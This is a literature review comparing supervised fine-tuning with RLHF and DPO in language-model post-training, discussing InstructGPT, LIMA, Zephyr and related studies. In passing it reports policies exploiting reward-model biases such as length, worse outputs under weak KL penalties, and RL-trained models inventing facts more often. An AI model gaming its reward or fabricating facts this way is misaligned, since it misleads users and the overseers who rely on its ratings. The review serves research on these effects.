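Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) formalise the connection between SFT and DPO in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*. They start with the general problem of making a policy behave as much like an expert as possible, with a KL penalty for leaving the base model. This is equivalent to searching over reward functions while keeping the policy optimal for the current reward. If the difference between policy and expert is measured by total variation, the objective reduces to the SFT loss plus terms that do not affect its gradient. SFT therefore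 learns a reward implicitly, and that reward is related to the policy in the same way as in DPO. They describe both methods as moving within one space of rewards paired with their optimal policies.

The derivation is not fully rigorous. It uses a formula for total variation that holds only when rewards lie within a fixed range, but log-probability ratios are unbounded. It also treats the starting model as already optimal for some initial reward. More importantly, sharing a space is weak agreement. Any policy that gives every response some probability is optimal for some reward, so almost any language-model training method moves within this space. SFT and DPO move through it in different directions, since SFT raises the implicit reward of demonstrations, while DPO widens the difference in implicit reward between a preferred response and a rejected one.

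In the derivation, the reference model appears in the SFT objective only as a constant, so it doesn't affect the gradient, and no KL penalty holds the policy near the base model. Wang, Cheng and colleagues suggest a lower learning rate as a remedy. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 200,000 chats and then ran DPO on preference data. For SFT, they cut the usual learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to a quarter of that value for Llama and a twentieth for Mistral. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

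| Model | SFT learning rate | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Usual | 5.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Smaller | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Usual | 5.7 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | Smaller | 6.7 | 21.5 |

The smaller rate improved the SFT models by a point or less and the final models by two to six points. How a developer runs SFT can therefore affect the gain from preference training more than it affects the SFT model. The missing KL penalty may not fully explain this. When Zhu and colleagues added an explicit KL penalty to ordinary SFT, results on mathematics hardly changed and most medical results got worse, though they ran no preference training afterwards.

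Wang, Cheng and colleagues also derived two other SFT losses in which the reference model does affect the gradient. With Llama, one of these lowered the win rate after SFT from 6.3 to 5.1 percent but raised it after DPO from 19.4 to 20.1 percent. With Mistral, it lowered the win rate after SFT from 6.7 to 6.2 percent and raised it after DPO from 21.5 to 23.1 percent. These differences are small, but the other loss gave the same pattern on both models, so the SFT model with the highest win rate is not always the best starting point for DPO.

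They also stopped SFT at various points and ran DPO on each of the resulting models. An estimate of the implicit reward rose quickly and levelled off by about 150 training steps, and the results after DPO followed much the same curve. This is consistent with preference training needing some SFT first but gaining little from more of it. The result plausibly carries over to reward-model RL, since that also uses the SFT model as its starting point and reference, but this experiment tested only DPO.

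### Does each stage undo the other?

Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, offer a more pessimistic theory. They argue that the second stage reverses some of the first stage's gains in either order, since RL after SFT raises the SFT loss and SFT after RL lowers the reward.

Their first theorem assumes that SFT has fitted the demonstrations perfectly. RL then multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales. The SFT loss changes by

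$$C = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y}\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\, r(x,y)\Big]$$

where both inner averages run over the demonstrator's responses. Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, guarantees that C is never negative. It is zero only if the reward is the same for all of the demonstrator's responses to a given prompt. This holds for learned and verifiable rewards alike.

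The mathematics is correct, but the conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the model matches the demonstrations perfectly. Such a model has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change to its probabilities must raise the loss. Suppose demonstrators give a good answer half the time and a mediocre one the other half, and the reward is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the other. With β at 1, RL raises the probability of the good answer from 50 to 73 percent. Users would be better off with the new model, but its SFT loss rises from 0.69 to 0.81 because it gives the mediocre answer less often than the demonstrators do.

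A higher SFT loss therefore does not prove that the assistant is worse, because the loss also rises when a model gives equally good answers in a different style. It can still indicate a problem, because demonstrations may teach things that the reward model does not score. If the demonstrations include correct dosages and the reward model scores only tone, RL could make the dosages less reliable without lowering the reward. A developer would have to test the dosages to find out, since the total loss combines such failures with harmless changes of wording.

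The theorem also does not show whether the two stages are substitutes or complements. That depends on how the base model, SFT alone, RL alone, and both stages together score on a common measure of quality. The SFT loss is not such a measure, because it is the objective of only one stage. RL could raise the SFT loss and still improve an SFT model far more than it would improve a base model.

The second theorem depends on a stronger assumption. Niu and colleagues suppose that RL has reached a local maximum of the reward and that later SFT moves the policy by at least some minimum amount. They also assume that any move away from the maximum lowers the reward in proportion to the distance, measured by KL divergence. It follows immediately that SFT lowers the reward, but the proof assumes this proportional loss rather than deriving it.

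SFT after ordinary RL may not lower the reward, because a KL penalty keeps RL from reaching the highest possible reward. In the example above, RL left the good answer at a probability of 73 percent. If the developer then runs SFT on new demonstrations that contain only good answers, that probability rises towards 100 percent, and the average reward rises too. SFT on answers that the reward model would score highly can thus raise the reward further after RL. The theorem describes a risk that arises when the demonstrations would score lower than what the policy already writes.

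Niu and colleagues tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 10,657 English sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. They used a verifiable reward of +1 for the correct label and −1 otherwise. When RL followed SFT, the SFT loss on test data jumped as soon as RL began and ended above the base model's. They report no accuracy for this order, so it is unclear whether the model became worse at judging grammar or only less likely to produce the expected text.

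When SFT followed RL, the reward fell sharply. An answer counted as correct if it contained the right label in any format, so a change of format alone cannot explain the fall. The interference was real, since the final accuracy was about 67 percent, compared with about 69 percent for the base model. But this result comes from one small model on one narrow task, and it could reflect a poor SFT set-up as much as a conflict between the methods. Scoring a model trained with SFT alone in the same way would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

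Wang, Cheng and colleagues found a similar effect with preference data and an outside judge. They split their SFT and preference data into four parts each and alternated between SFT and DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 7.0 percent after the first round of DPO and fell to 5.1 after the next round of SFT. The second and third rounds of DPO raised it to 11.3 and 12.9, but the SFT that followed each lowered it to 8.9 and 8.4. The fourth round of DPO did not raise it again. Because the judge compared whole answers, these drops reflect worse responses, not just a higher loss. They support the claim that imitation can undo preference training, at least when the demonstrations are ordinary chat data and the policy has already moved beyond them.

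## Human ratings of models with and without the reinforcement learning stage

The standard view that reinforcement learning improves on imitation comes largely from two OpenAI studies, published in 2020 and 2022. In both, paid labelers clearly preferred answers from models trained with SFT and then RL to answers from models trained with SFT alone. The reward models were trained on human preferences, so the results apply directly to RLHF. But neither study tested a model trained with RL alone, so the results don't show whether SFT raises or lowers the gain from RL.

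### Summaries of Reddit posts

People who write long posts on Reddit often add a summary of one or two sentences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used about 123,000 such posts to train GPT-3-style models, with the posters' own summaries as the demonstrations for SFT. Labelers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries to provide preference data for the reward model used in RL with PPO.

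Labelers preferred summaries from an RL model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original writers' own summaries 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an SFT model ten times as large. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures imply that the small RL model would beat the large SFT model about 67 percent of the time. At 6.7 billion parameters, 45 percent of the RL model's summaries received the top score of 7 out of 7, compared with 20 percent of the SFT model's and 23 percent of the writers' own.

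The SFT model had thus nearly matched the people it imitated, so more demonstrations of the same quality could hardly have improved it much. RL added new information from the judgments of labelers whom the researchers had trained and monitored. Better demonstrations might have closed part of the gap. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing high-quality summaries, which would have been too expensive. The measured gain therefore reflects both RL and the new human judgments.

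Some of the gain also came from the RL models writing longer summaries, which cover more of a post. Correcting statistically for length lowered the RL models' win rate against the post authors' summaries by about 5 percentage points, though the larger model still won about 65 percent of the time. Length explained about a third of the gap between SFT and RL at 6.7 billion parameters.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On a seven-point scale, the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model trained on Reddit scored 4.41, and the RL model, which was not trained on news summaries either, scored 5.25. A model of the same size trained with SFT on news summaries scored 5.40. Training on preferences about Reddit summaries thus produced most of the improvement that training on news demonstrations did, which suggests that the two kinds of data overlap.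 The study did not include a model trained with both news demonstrations and RL, so it could not show how much they overlap.

RL could also make the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues used an earlier reward model to train a series of policies with progressively weaker KL penalties. Human ratings rose at first but then fell, and eventually the summaries with higher reward were worse.

### InstructGPT

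Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from one task to the wide range of requests that OpenAI's customers sent to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts and ranked model responses to 33,000. The RL stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The study covered models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters.

Labelers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, the SFT models, and then the RL models, which they rated highest. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, to GPT-3 with the chosen prompt in 71 percent, and to the largest SFT model in about 73 percent. They even preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Contractors who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly, so the RL models had not just learned the preferences of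 particular labelers.

The 73 percent win rate is the best measure of what RL added, but it may understate how often InstructGPT gave the better answer. Labelers also agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. If all comparisons were equally hard and labelers made independent mistakes, each labeler would pick the better answer about 84 percent of the time, so even a model that was better on every prompt would win only 84 percent of comparisons. By this rough calculation, InstructGPT gave the better answer on about 85 percent of prompts. However, some disagreement reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes, and those prompts have no single better answer.

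Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT baseline for 16 passes through the demonstrations. Its loss on held-out demonstrations rose after the first pass, but human ratings kept improving. The researchers then chose the final version by its reward-model score, so preference data influenced the "SFT only" model too. This probably made the baseline stronger and the gain from RL look smaller.

InstructGPT's RL stage started from a different SFT model than this baseline, one trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in. The 73 percent win rate therefore compares two separately trained models, not one model before and after RL. Ouyang and colleagues also tried starting RL after one pass instead of two, and with other amounts of pretraining text, and found that these choices had little effect on the final ratings. This fits the idea that RL needs some SFT first but gains little from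 more of it, although every version they tried had at least one full pass.

For the largest model, RL took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of total computation), about twelve times as much as SFT. Pretraining had taken 3,640, so both stages used little compute compared with building a larger model.

### Where the SFT model did as well or better

*Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which OpenAI published when it made the InstructGPT models its default, gives separate figures for the SFT models. The table shows OpenAI's reported results, with shares of responses as percentages.

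| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with invented facts (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Responses appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

Labelers counted invented facts on tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt. InstructGPT invented facts more than twice as often as the SFT models. Ouyang and colleagues give a rate of 21 percent for InstructGPT instead of 17, which makes the difference larger. SFT accounted for nearly all of the improvement in toxicity and most of the gain in appropriateness.

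OpenAI gave no rate of invented facts for the SFT model from which RL started, so it is unclear whether RL taught the model to invent them. The SFT baseline may also have written less, which would have left less room for invented facts. In a separate toxicity test, it was the least toxic model but also the least preferred, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that its responses may have been very short or degenerate.

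RL had its clearest advantage on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More detailed results for the largest models show that the SFT model often avoided falsehoods by saying little. When a prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, 85 percent of the SFT model's answers were true, but only 21 percent were both true and informative, compared with 61 and 32 percent for InstructGPT. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, InstructGPT did better on both measures.

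RL also lowered scores on some public tests. On SQuAD 2, a reading comprehension test, the largest SFT model scored 65.9 when given worked examples, and the largest model after ordinary RL scored 52.0. Mixing pretraining text into the RL stage raised the score to 69.9 without much effect on labelers' preferences. InstructGPT is the study's name for the models trained with this mixture.

### Which tasks suit which method

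Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on two public collections of tasks with written instructions, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. They chose the version of each model with the highest reward-model score. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model in 78 percent of comparisons and the T0 model in 79 percent.

RL accounts for only part of this result. The SFT model, trained on about 13,000 prompts, already beat the FLAN model roughly 70 percent of the time and the T0 model 73 percent. A small set of demonstrations on the right kinds of request thus helped more than a million examples of other kinds. More FLAN examples would not have helped much, because the reward-model score stopped rising after about 400,000.

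Ouyang and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results of FLAN and T0. The first is that public datasets favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18 percent of customers' prompts. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57 percent, and chat, rewriting and summarization most of the rest. The second is that public datasets contain too little variety in their inputs.

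These shares suggest that instruction tuning and reward-model RL help with different kinds of task. If RL helps most where judging an answer is easier than writing one, it should add little to tasks such as classifying a review as positive or negative. It should add most to open-ended requests such as writing a short story, which were also the kind customers made most often. This is an inference from the mix of tasks, since Ouyang and colleagues did not report RL's advantage over SFT by type of task.

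### A thousand demonstrations and no reinforcement learning

Even after InstructGPT and ChatGPT succeeded, not everyone thought RL was essential. The essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that imitation works nearly as well for commercial purposes. A commenter objected that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, but this leaves out SFT, which alone had raised ratings well above GPT-3's in the InstructGPT study.

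In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how well a model could perform with imitation alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, on 1,000 demonstrations. They took 750 from online forums and how-to articles and 50 from an existing instruction dataset, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They varied the prompts but kept the answers in one style, that of a helpful assistant. As with InstructGPT's SFT baseline, loss on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, so they picked the final version by hand.

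Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged its answer equal or better in 65 percent of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. LIMA also did better than a version of the same base model trained on 52,000 examples. The researchers rated 50 of the answers themselves, judging half of them excellent and 12 percent failures.

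These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour. Labelers strictly preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's in 57 percent of cases and Claude's in 54 percent, and both had been through RL (with AI feedback in Claude's case). Still, LIMA, trained on 1,000 demonstrations and no preference data, did better than DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, a striking result in 2023.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of RL, because the assistants also had different base models and data. The direct test would have been to add RL to LIMA. Comparing LIMA with OpenAI's earlier text-davinci-002 would also have helped. According to a description by OpenAI quoted in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, DaVinci003 used PPO, while text-davinci-002 was a supervised model whose training data included human demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. If LIMA had beaten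 both by a similar margin, LIMA's base model or data would have been a more likely cause than its lack of RL.

The test prompts may also have favoured LIMA, because the researchers wrote 230 of the 300 themselves. A different group of them had written the training prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the groups had been in contact and shared some assumptions. LIMA was trained on 13 examples of how to handle sensitive requests. It responded safely to 80 percent of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

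### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explain LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis, under which a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which style and format to use with people. A small set of demonstrations should then be enough. The hypothesis also implies that instruction tuning and RL are close substitutes, because once either had taught the model the right style, the other would add little.

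The strongest support for this view in the LIMA study comes from experiments on smaller models, in which GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 6. Models trained on 2,000 carefully filtered forum answers were rated clearly higher than models trained on 2,000 unfiltered ones. More varied prompts also improved ratings, while adding more data alone helped little.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, replied that such ratings miss much of what training does. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on growing amounts of data and measured accuracy on mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps of reasoning. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* as a power law,

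$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where *b* is a constant fitted to each model and task. Every tenfold increase in data thus multiplied accuracy by about the same factor, within the range they tested. There was no sign that performance levelled off after a small set of examples.

They also trained Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and, separately, on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The LIMA-trained model answered 14.7 percent of the test problems correctly, and the GSM8K-trained model 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's instructions for judges, it preferred the less accurate model in 84.4 percent of cases and the more accurate one in only 0.24 percent. On the multi-step questions, GPT-4o preferred the more accurate model.

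Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of models trained on increasing amounts of data to find out what the extra examples taught. Formatting errors had mostly gone after 100 examples, but reasoning errors continued to fall. This continuing fall is more convincing than their finding that total mistakes track reasoning errors more closely than formatting errors. That correlation is weak evidence because, for Llama 3 8B on mathematics, r² was 0.98 for reasoning errors and 0.93 for formatting errors, and the comparison covered only four levels of training.

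This is evidence against the claim that a small dataset is enough for every task. The study used only SFT, so it does not show whether RL could have produced the same improvement. For mathematics, RL would usually use a verifiable reward rather than a learned judge, which might favor chatty answers as GPT-4o does.

Later work suggests that the hypothesis holds better for some tasks than for others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) took the superficial part of what aligned models had learned and added it to their base models. This was enough to make responses safe and free of toxic language, but the resulting models still did worse than the fully aligned models on school mathematics and TruthfulQA.

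*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement comes from undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance. It then restates the hypothesis as the claim that a pretrained model makes this program much shorter for many tasks. A small dataset, a change to a few parameters and a well-written prompt all count as short programs.

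Under this definition, whether the hypothesis is true can depend on the task and the level of performance required. The hypothesis also no longer implies that instruction tuning and RL are substitutes. A short program may be enough to make an adequate assistant, but a developer may still need preference data, more demonstrations or both to make an excellent one.

### Judging answers and writing them

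Meta came to rely on preferences for a practical reason. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company set aside millions of demonstrations from outside sources and trained its assistant on a smaller number written by its own contractors. Results improved, and Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. This agrees with LIMA that quality matters more than quantity, though Meta's set was more than 27 times as large as LIMA's.

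Meta's researchers then compared the contractors' answers with the SFT model's on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often as good. They concluded that they could put more of the contractors' effort into preference annotation for RLHF, and went on to collect more than 1.4 million comparisons.

The argument for this shift is that people can judge answers better than they can write them. Someone who writes no better than the model can teach it little by example, but can still choose the better of two answers, even when both are better than anything they would have written. SFT on human demonstrations therefore limits the model to roughly the demonstrators' writing ability, and training on comparisons can improve it further. In the Reddit results, the SFT model stayed slightly below the quality of the human summaries and the RL model went far above it, which fits this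 argument well. The theory that checking is easier than generating gives a deeper explanation for this pattern.

On this account, demonstrations are most valuable while people write much better than the model, and comparisons become more valuable as the model catches up. Stronger demonstrators, including more capable models, would delay this shift.

*Llama 2* provides less evidence than its influence might suggest. The check covered only 180 examples, and Meta did not train another model on further demonstrations to see what they would have added. Judging answers also has limits, especially when the answers are similar. Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with contractors 81 percent of the time when they had marked one answer as significantly better, but only 55 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, when they had marked the difference as negligible or were unsure. Contractors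 also agreed with each other less on similar answers. As a model improves and its answers become harder to tell apart, each comparison may therefore provide less information.

### What human ratings can miss

Labeler ratings give the RL model an advantage because it was trained to score well on a reward model that predicts labelers' choices, and those choices then decide the comparison. If labelers have a bias, the reward model can learn it and the policy can exploit it. An SFT model picks up its demonstrators' habits, but it isn't trained towards what raters prefer.

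Length is the best-documented example. Stiennon and colleagues had people edit summaries to improve them, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edits made a summary shorter, other labelers preferred the edited version 76 percent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 percent of the time. The reward model thus favored length more than the people whose judgments it was trained on. Lambert writes that RLHF more broadly tends to produce "chattiness", meaning longer responses, bulleted lists, heavy formatting and emojis. Lambert adds that making a model more fun to use has value, so a preference for style is not always a mistake.

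Tone can also influence ratings. Ouyang and colleagues told labelers to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Different instructions could have made the model overconfident instead. If labelers reward a confident tone and cannot check the facts, RL will make the model sound confident whether or not it is right. GPT-4o's preference for the less accurate mathematics answers shows how far a judge's ratings can diverge from correctness, although human raters might have checked the calculations.

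Labelers also differ from users. Those who rated InstructGPT had not written the prompts and did not know how customers would use the answers, and OpenAI collected only one person's rating for most comparisons. Some faults are hard to see from that position. An invented detail can read as smoothly as a true one, so a labeler who compares two summaries without checking the source may prefer the fuller one. When OpenAI asked its labelers directly about invented facts, they flagged more than twice as many responses from InstructGPT as from the SFT models, even though InstructGPT had won most of the overall comparisons.

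## Controlled experiments that hold the teacher or the data fixed

Many open models learn from demonstrations that a teacher model writes and from preferences that a stronger critic model supplies by judging which response is better. Because the critic is stronger, the preference stage brings in better supervision as well as a different training method, so comparing the open model before and after that stage cannot separate the two effects.

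In a typical case, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) trained Mistral 7B with SFT on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5, then with DPO on 64,000 prompts, each with four responses rated by GPT-4. The DPO stage may have helped because comparisons teach a model things that demonstrations cannot, or simply because GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at recognizing good answers.

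### Imitating the critic

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by having the critic model write the demonstrations too. They trained base models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families using about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their ChatGPT conversations. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude served as teachers, and GPT-4 and Claude as critics.

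The SFT-only models learned from demonstrations for every prompt, while the two-stage models learned from demonstrations for 10 percent of the prompts and then, through DPO, from the critic's preferences on the other 90 percent. A tenth seemed enough for the first stage because Llama 7B did nearly as well after SFT on a tenth of the prompts as on all of them. Each preference pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the SFT model. This pairing produced better final models than the usual method of pairing two responses from the SFT model.

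On AlpacaEval, a judge compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The critic also served as the judge, using the same prompt, so the two-stage models had trained on the preferences of the judge that scored them.

| Demonstrations | Preferences | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, all prompts | None | The starting point for comparison |
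| GPT-3.5, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Higher, with gains that could exceed 10 points |
| GPT-4, all prompts | None | As high as with GPT-3.5 demonstrations and GPT-4 preferences, or higher |
| GPT-4, 10% of prompts | GPT-4, 90% of prompts | Little or no higher than SFT on GPT-4's answers to all prompts |

After SFT on GPT-3.5's answers, feedback from GPT-4 improved every base model, though Llama 7B improved much less than the others. But SFT on GPT-4's answers matched or beat that two-stage pipeline for every base model, and adding GPT-4's feedback after that SFT helped little. The pattern was the same when Claude was both teacher and critic, and Claude's feedback did not improve Llama 7B at all beyond SFT on Claude's answers.

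None of these experiments trained a model on preferences alone, so they cannot measure the interaction between SFT and preference training. They do measure how the gain from AI feedback depends on the quality of the demonstrations. Better demonstrations reduced that gain from 10 points or more in some cases to almost nothing, so good demonstrations and AI feedback were substitutes here.

The base model also mattered. To find out why Llama 7B gained so little, Sharma and colleagues swapped two models' preference data, so each trained on comparisons of the other's responses. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

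| Model trained | Preferences over Llama 7B's responses | Preferences over Mistral 7B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Using Mistral's responses in the preference data instead of Llama's added 2.6 points for either model, a difference within the noise, while starting from Mistral instead of Llama added 23.5 points. Poor responses in the preference data therefore do not explain Llama's small gain. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the internal representations a model acquires in pretraining limit how much it can learn from preferences.

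### Why imitation can win

Imitation did surprisingly well on a test of preferences, even against models trained on the judge's own preferences. Sharma and colleagues offer an explanation based on a bandit problem, a simulated choice among a fixed set of 100 actions with different rewards. The teacher's choices centre on the 80th percentile of reward and the untrained student's on the 40th.

Sharma and colleagues compare two policies. One imitates 500,000 of the teacher's actions, and the other learns from 500,000 pairs of the student's own actions, labeled according to the true reward. For the second, they fit a reward model to the pairs and compute the exact optimal policy under a KL penalty, with the student as the reference model and β = 0.1. This policy improves on the student but earns less reward on average than the one that imitates the teacher.

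Because this policy only reweights the student's own probabilities, it gains little from responses the student almost never gives. Suppose the student gives an excellent answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model correctly scores it one point above the rest. With β at 0.1, the answer's probability rises by a factor of about 22,000, but only to about 2 percent. The reward model is also unlikely to score the answer correctly, because it would have appeared only about once in a million sampled responses. A smaller β would raise the probability further, but the policy would also exploit the reward model's errors more strongly.

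Feedback can outperform imitation if the student's samples already include actions better than the teacher's usual ones. Preference training shifts the student toward the best of these, while SFT reproduces the teacher's poorer choices along with the good ones. On this account, imitation suits a student far below its teacher, and feedback becomes more useful as the student catches up. Meta gave much the same reason for moving its contractors from writing answers to comparing them.

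The bandit explains only part of the experiment. With GPT-3.5 as teacher, the preference data contained no GPT-4 responses, so DPO had none of that quality to reinforce. With GPT-4 as teacher, every pair included a GPT-4 response, so a lack of good examples cannot explain why feedback added so little. A more likely reason is that GPT-4 preferred its own answer to the weaker model's in most pairs. The label would then nearly always have been predictable from which model wrote the response, and the preference data would have contained little information that the demonstrations did not. Pairs of closer quality might have taught the model more, although training on pairs sampled only from the SFT model gave worse results.

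### How far the result extends

GPT-4 was the teacher, critic and judge in the main comparison, and Claude had all three roles in the repetition. Tunstall and colleagues warn that GPT-4 as a judge is biased towards long answers and towards models trained on its outputs. A model that copies GPT-4's style may therefore win comparisons for its style alone. Training on GPT-4's preferences also gives the two-stage models an advantage, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Having Claude judge the models trained with GPT-4, and GPT-4 judge those trained with Claude, would show how much of the result depends on using the same model for training and judging.

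The algorithm is another limit, because the main experiments used DPO, which Sharma and colleagues chose for its simplicity and effectiveness. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two algorithms with other choices in the recipe held fixed and found that PPO did better by up to 2.5 percent in mathematics and 1.2 percent in general domains. Better preference data brought gains of up to 8 percent in instruction following and truthfulness. These figures suggest that a reward model and PPO would not have changed the conclusion about AI feedback much. However, Swamy and colleagues found a larger advantage for online training on summaries, which suggests that the change could have been greater.

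Sharma and colleagues warn against extending their conclusion to human feedback, where studies have repeatedly found gains over SFT. People who must write thousands of answers may lack the knowledge or motivation to write good ones, yet still prefer long, detailed answers. They are therefore stronger critics than teachers, so their preferences add information even when the same people wrote the demonstrations. Comparisons are also cheaper than demonstrations to collect from people, but may be more expensive to collect from a language model, which must process two full responses.

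*RLAIF vs. RLHF* provides evidence that reinforcement learning from a learned reward model can improve on SFT even when the AI labeler is not much larger than the policy. It used preferences from an off-the-shelf language model to train a separate reward model for summarization and for helpful and harmless dialogue. The results were comparable to RLHF, and RLAIF beat an SFT baseline even when the labeler was the same size as the policy. However, size is only a rough measure of ability, and the SFT baseline may have been trained on mediocre demonstrations.

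### Preference training without prior SFT

Tunstall and colleagues ran one of the best-known tests of whether preference training needs SFT. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways and scored the resulting models on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to rate answers to two-turn questions on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76 |
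| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated responses | 6.19 | 78.54 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |

Tunstall and colleagues conclude that models cannot learn from feedback at all without SFT. The scores do not establish this, because there is no score for the base model, Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval, DPO added only 0.42 points after SFT. If DPO alone raised the base model's win rate by more than that, the interaction is negative and the methods are substitutes. They are complements only if the base model would have won more than 30.34 percent of the comparisons, or 30.0 percent if the interaction is measured in log-odds. A base model that gives rambling answers could easily have won fewer.

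The gain of 0.42 points is also well within the sampling error, and the gain of 0.36 on MT-Bench is hard to interpret. The Interconnects newsletter post *RLHF progress* notes that researchers often treat small MT-Bench differences as noise. Training with DPO for only one epoch (a single pass through the data) understates what it can add. The released Zephyr model was trained with DPO for three epochs and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60 percent on AlpacaEval. But when SFT lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO training made the model worse.

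The ablation does show clearly how DPO failed on its own. When asked what position a runner is in after overtaking the second person in a race, the DPO-only model gave the correct answer but then failed to end its turn, repeatedly printing the chat template's markers for the system, the user and the assistant.

The DPO loss may explain this, because it depends on the difference between the two responses in a pair. Both follow the same template, so the pair gives little information about when to stop. SFT raises the probability of every token in the demonstration, including the one that ends it. If the template was the main problem, a short round of SFT might have fixed it.

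Reinforcement learning can avoid this failure because it samples whole responses and can penalize one that never ends. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning without SFT cut the average length of Llama 3.1 8B's responses on AlpacaEval from 26,514 to 1,177, as measured by the benchmark. Their reward compared each response with a demonstration and also penalized long repetitions, though training remained stable without that penalty.

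Other preference methods also seem to benefit from a separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues found in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* that one-stage methods did worse than methods that start with SFT, so they added an explicit SFT stage to the one-stage methods.

The additional SFT in the Zephyr ablation allows a second comparison, with the data nearly fixed. Imitating the top-rated responses lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by about 7 points, while DPO, which used the same responses along with lower-rated ones, raised it slightly. This suggests that the contrast between responses was useful. However, GPT-4 selected the top-rated responses but generally did not write them, since they came from a mix of models. The four models did not include Sharma and colleagues' stronger alternative, SFT on the critic's own answers.

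### One set of demonstrations, used in two ways

Wang and colleagues removed the mismatch between teacher and critic altogether by building the reward from the demonstrations themselves. In their method, reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR), the model writes eight responses to each prompt. The reward for a response *y* is the cosine of the angle between its embedding E(*y*) and that of the demonstration *y*\*:

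$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y) \cdot E(y^*)}{\lVert E(y)\rVert \, \lVert E(y^*)\rVert}$$

SFT and RLSR learn from the same demonstrations, but RLSR, unlike SFT, gives credit for responses that say much the same thing in different words. Comparing them therefore holds the teacher and the data fixed while changing how the model learns.

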